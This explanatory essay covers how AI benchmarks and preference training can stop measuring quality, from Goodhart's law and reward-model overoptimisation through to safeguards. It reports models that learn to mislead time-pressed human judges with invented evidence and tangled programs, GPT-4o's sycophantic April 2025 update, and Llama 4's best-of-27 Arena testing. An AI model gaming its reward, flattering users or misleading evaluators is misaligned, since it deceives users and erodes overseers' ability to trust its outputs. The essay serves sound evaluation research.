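Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models in a similar order. If a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agree just as closely, there is little reason to think they measure different things.

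Many benchmarks failed these checks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same one. In some cases, two benchmarks with the same kind of question or scoring agreed more closely than two meant to measure the same concept.

The results for capabilities don't prove that the benchmarks are invalid, because the models ranged from very small to very large. A large model tends to be better than a small one at nearly everything, just as adults beat small children at running and arithmetic. Desai and colleagues could reduce this effect by comparing models of similar overall strength. Weak agreement between safety benchmarks needn't be a flaw either, since "safety" covers several things that don't necessarily go together. But a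 buyer who sees one safety score should ask which of those things it measures.

Their result for BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, is harder to explain away. Developers often report how many of these questions a model answers correctly, and this is often the only bias score in recent commercial releases. But the models' ranking on this score was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A buyer who compares these scores may therefore be learning which model reasons best and very little about which one treats people fairly.

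## Keeping the measure valid once models are trained or ranked on it

A measure can agree well with outcomes and still fail once people use it to train or choose models. Suppose an evaluator finds that memos that cite contract clauses are usually better, because analysts who cite clauses have generally read the contract. If a developer then trains a model to cite clauses, the model will cite them in every memo, whether or not they matter, and the citations will no longer separate good memos from bad ones.

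In *overoptimisation*, a measure that tracks quality among ordinary outputs stops tracking it among outputs selected for their high scores on that measure. Rubric gaming is one form of overoptimisation. The general rule is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

### How far a score can be pushed

Part of any score is error, so picking the highest of many scores favours lucky errors as well as good outputs. If quality and error are independent, follow the bell curve and vary by the same amount, outputs that score 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point better than the average output, and those that score 4 points above are 2 points better. Outputs with higher scores are still likely to be better, but by less than the scores suggest.

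Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that true quality can also fall. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, selected answers that scored well on a small model, and checked them against the large one. As they selected harder, the large model's score rose, levelled off and then dropped, although the small model's score kept rising. When they chose the best of n answers, the gain in true quality followed

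gain = d(a − bd).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of n answers, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b).

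With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, the best of about 150 gains 1.00, and the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, whose formula has log d in place of the second d.

Some developers train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, but this doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent overoptimisation either, and may have made it worse.

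More preference data allows more optimisation, but the returns are small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows, or d². Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation risks doing harm. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 12 per cent, since √(log 100,000 / log 10,000) is 1.12. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern well, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

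Both Gao and Aouad used a reward model as the ground truth. Their curves show what happens when a small model imperfectly imitates a larger one, but they can't reveal a fault that the larger model shares with people, such as a bias toward confident answers.

### When the judges can't check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training of this kind also fools people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and one based on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked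 code in a pilot study.

Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more when they were right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
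| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests. The evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier.

However, the training set-up had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the code and found that it cut each passage off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and its reward didn't depend on whether its evidence was real.

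They reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it fell from about 52 to about 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, though they doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

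Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long texts is common, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the specific reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either.

That is a fair description of many workplaces, but the original paper presented the result as a consequence of standard training, and the rerun undermines that. The narrower finding that remains is that people approved more wrong answers after training in which the reward couldn't depend on the facts. A developer who trains a model on verdicts about supplier contracts should therefore make sure that both the model and the judge can read clause 14.

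### Why training makes outputs alike

Preference training can also reduce variety when nobody has misjudged a fact. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to *typicality bias*, a tendency of raters to favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and trust what is easy to read. The paper models the reward that raters give as

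reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text) + noise,

where the probability is how likely a model was to write that text before any preference training. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good answers tends to win.

To measure α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. They compared the answers' helpfulness ratings with the probabilities assigned by two base models, which were trained to predict text but not on preferences. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each ±0.07. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 0.57 would mean that an answer whose tokens were on average 2.7 times as probable as the other answer's wins about 64 per cent of the time.

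Equally correct outputs can differ in quality. Predictable text may also be clearer, so some of the 0.57 may be a deserved reward for clarity.

Training then amplifies the preference. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight β. If several answers are equally good, the best policy under this penalty raises each one's original probability to the power

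γ = 1 + α/β

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a base model has four equally good metaphors for time. The starting shares here are invented:

| Metaphor | Before training | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| Weaver | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| Thief | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| Tide | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

A small bias in each vote can therefore produce something close to the repeated river metaphors in *Artificial Hivemind*. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would reproduce the raters' preference more closely. A weaker penalty makes γ larger. The formula can't use the measured 0.57 directly, because the experiment used the average probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer.

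Zhang and colleagues recover some variety by asking the model for several answers and the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are too varied for their purpose, and that training on examples can bring models closer to the right level whether they start with too much variety or too little. But it too finds that preference training tends to reduce variety, and that collecting more preferences doesn't fix this.

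### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

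Before the release, the new version generally did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery either, although its own rules for the model discouraged it. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

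The trial with users was a weaker check than it appeared, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, as they did slightly in HUMAINE, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the trial. Of the evidence OpenAI describes, only the testers' impressions didn't depend on users' approval or on tests written in advance.

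OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can tell how much weight the testers' warning deserved at the time.

### Llama 4 and the best of 27

Meta released its Llama 4 models in the same month. The launch text, which Willison quotes, promoted the Maverick model with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers noticed this version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, wasn't the one people could download. When Arena added the released version, it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

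The word "experimental" disclosed the difference, but someone choosing a model could easily have taken 1417 as the rating of the one on offer. The conversational version may have been more pleasant to talk to, so the votes could have been accurate for that version and still have misled anyone who downloaded the other.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before the launch, or 43 including those on Arena's image leaderboard. Developers could publish their preferred version's score and keep the others private. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates ratings, because the best of many scores is partly luck. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

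"The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Its simulation results are also inconsistent. The summary of one section gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the text below it gives about 50 points from 20.

Arena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and that the two identical copies differed by no more than statistical noise. It put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may submit as many versions as it has capacity to test.

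Arena is right about the noise, but the noise creates the advantage. The two copies' ratings had margins of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. With that much error, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to a 53 per cent win rate against an equally good model. New votes remove this error if the ranking counts only votes cast after the version is chosen.

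New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from fitting the model to what Arena's voters like. According to The Decoder, Arena considers it "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit millions of people's preferences. That is true as far as those preferences match quality. But Singh and colleagues found that a model can gain on an Arena-based test without improving much elsewhere. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses a model as its judge, so the gain may not be the same size in human votes. The small benefit on other tasks still suggests that the training improved the model's performance on the test more than its general ability.

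### Safeguards and what they cost

Five precautions might have helped in these cases, though none would have been enough in both:

| Safeguard | GPT-4o update | Llama 4 on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| A measure never used in training | A test for flattery would probably have caught the change | New votes on the released model would have exposed the gap before the launch |
| A second panel | Useful only if the judges weren't the people being flattered | Slower readers might have been less taken with the chatty style |
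| Rotating criteria | Useful only if flattery was among the criteria | Little help, because users already bring new requests |
| Regular blind reading by experts | Testers sensed a problem, but nobody had asked them about flattery | Readers could have compared the Arena version with the released one |
| Authority to stop a release | Would have let the testers' doubts outweigh the numbers | Arena would have needed the power to withhold the rating |

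Keeping a measure out of training means paying for data that can't improve the model. The reserved measure also becomes less valid as it is used to choose between versions. A developer who tests 27 versions on it and keeps the best has optimised for it, even without any training. It is safer to choose a version with a different measure and use the reserved one only once, on the version that will be released. Singh and colleagues propose that Arena publish every private score and limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes can correct a rating that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the model was fitted to the voters' preferences.

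A second panel roughly doubles the cost of judging and adds little if it is similar to the first. Another thousand ChatGPT users would probably have liked the flattering update too. The second panel should have an advantage over the first, such as access to the source documents, more time or no personal stake in the answer. For advice about a quarrel, the second panel could be people who aren't part of it.

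Rotating the criteria makes it harder for a model to score well by learning one trick, but scores from different months are no longer comparable. The evaluator can link them by scoring one batch of outputs twice, once under the old criteria and once under the new. Rotation also can't reveal a fault that none of the criteria cover.

Expert reading is slow but not very expensive by a developer's standards. Having three writers each read 400 pairs would cost $9,000 at the $7.50 a pair paid in the study of literary imitations, and more for long documents. The margin of error would be about five percentage points, so a small decline could go unnoticed for several rounds. The readers should sometimes compare the new model with one from a year earlier, because gradual change is hard to see between consecutive versions. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled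 like anyone else, so someone should check the facts before the experts read.

OpenAI has promised to block releases on qualitative signals, even when its trials with users look good. The cost is delay, often for nothing. If a delay costs c, a bad release costs L, and the objection has a probability p of being right, stopping is worthwhile when

p > c/L.

If a bad release is ten times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 10 per cent. A tester who is right one time in five should therefore be able to stop a release, even though four out of five of those delays will be unnecessary. To estimate how often a tester is right, the developer has to record every objection, including the ones it overruled, and what happened afterwards.

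A veto can also impose the testers' own tastes on millions of users. If testers are asked to point to particular outputs and say whom they would harm, others can check the objection, and the developer can use the delay to test it. But the testers behind the GPT-4o warning could say only that something felt off, so a vague objection should at least be enough to pause a release while someone looks for the cause. Some of the testers should also be new each time, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until the same five people stop objecting is optimising for their tastes.
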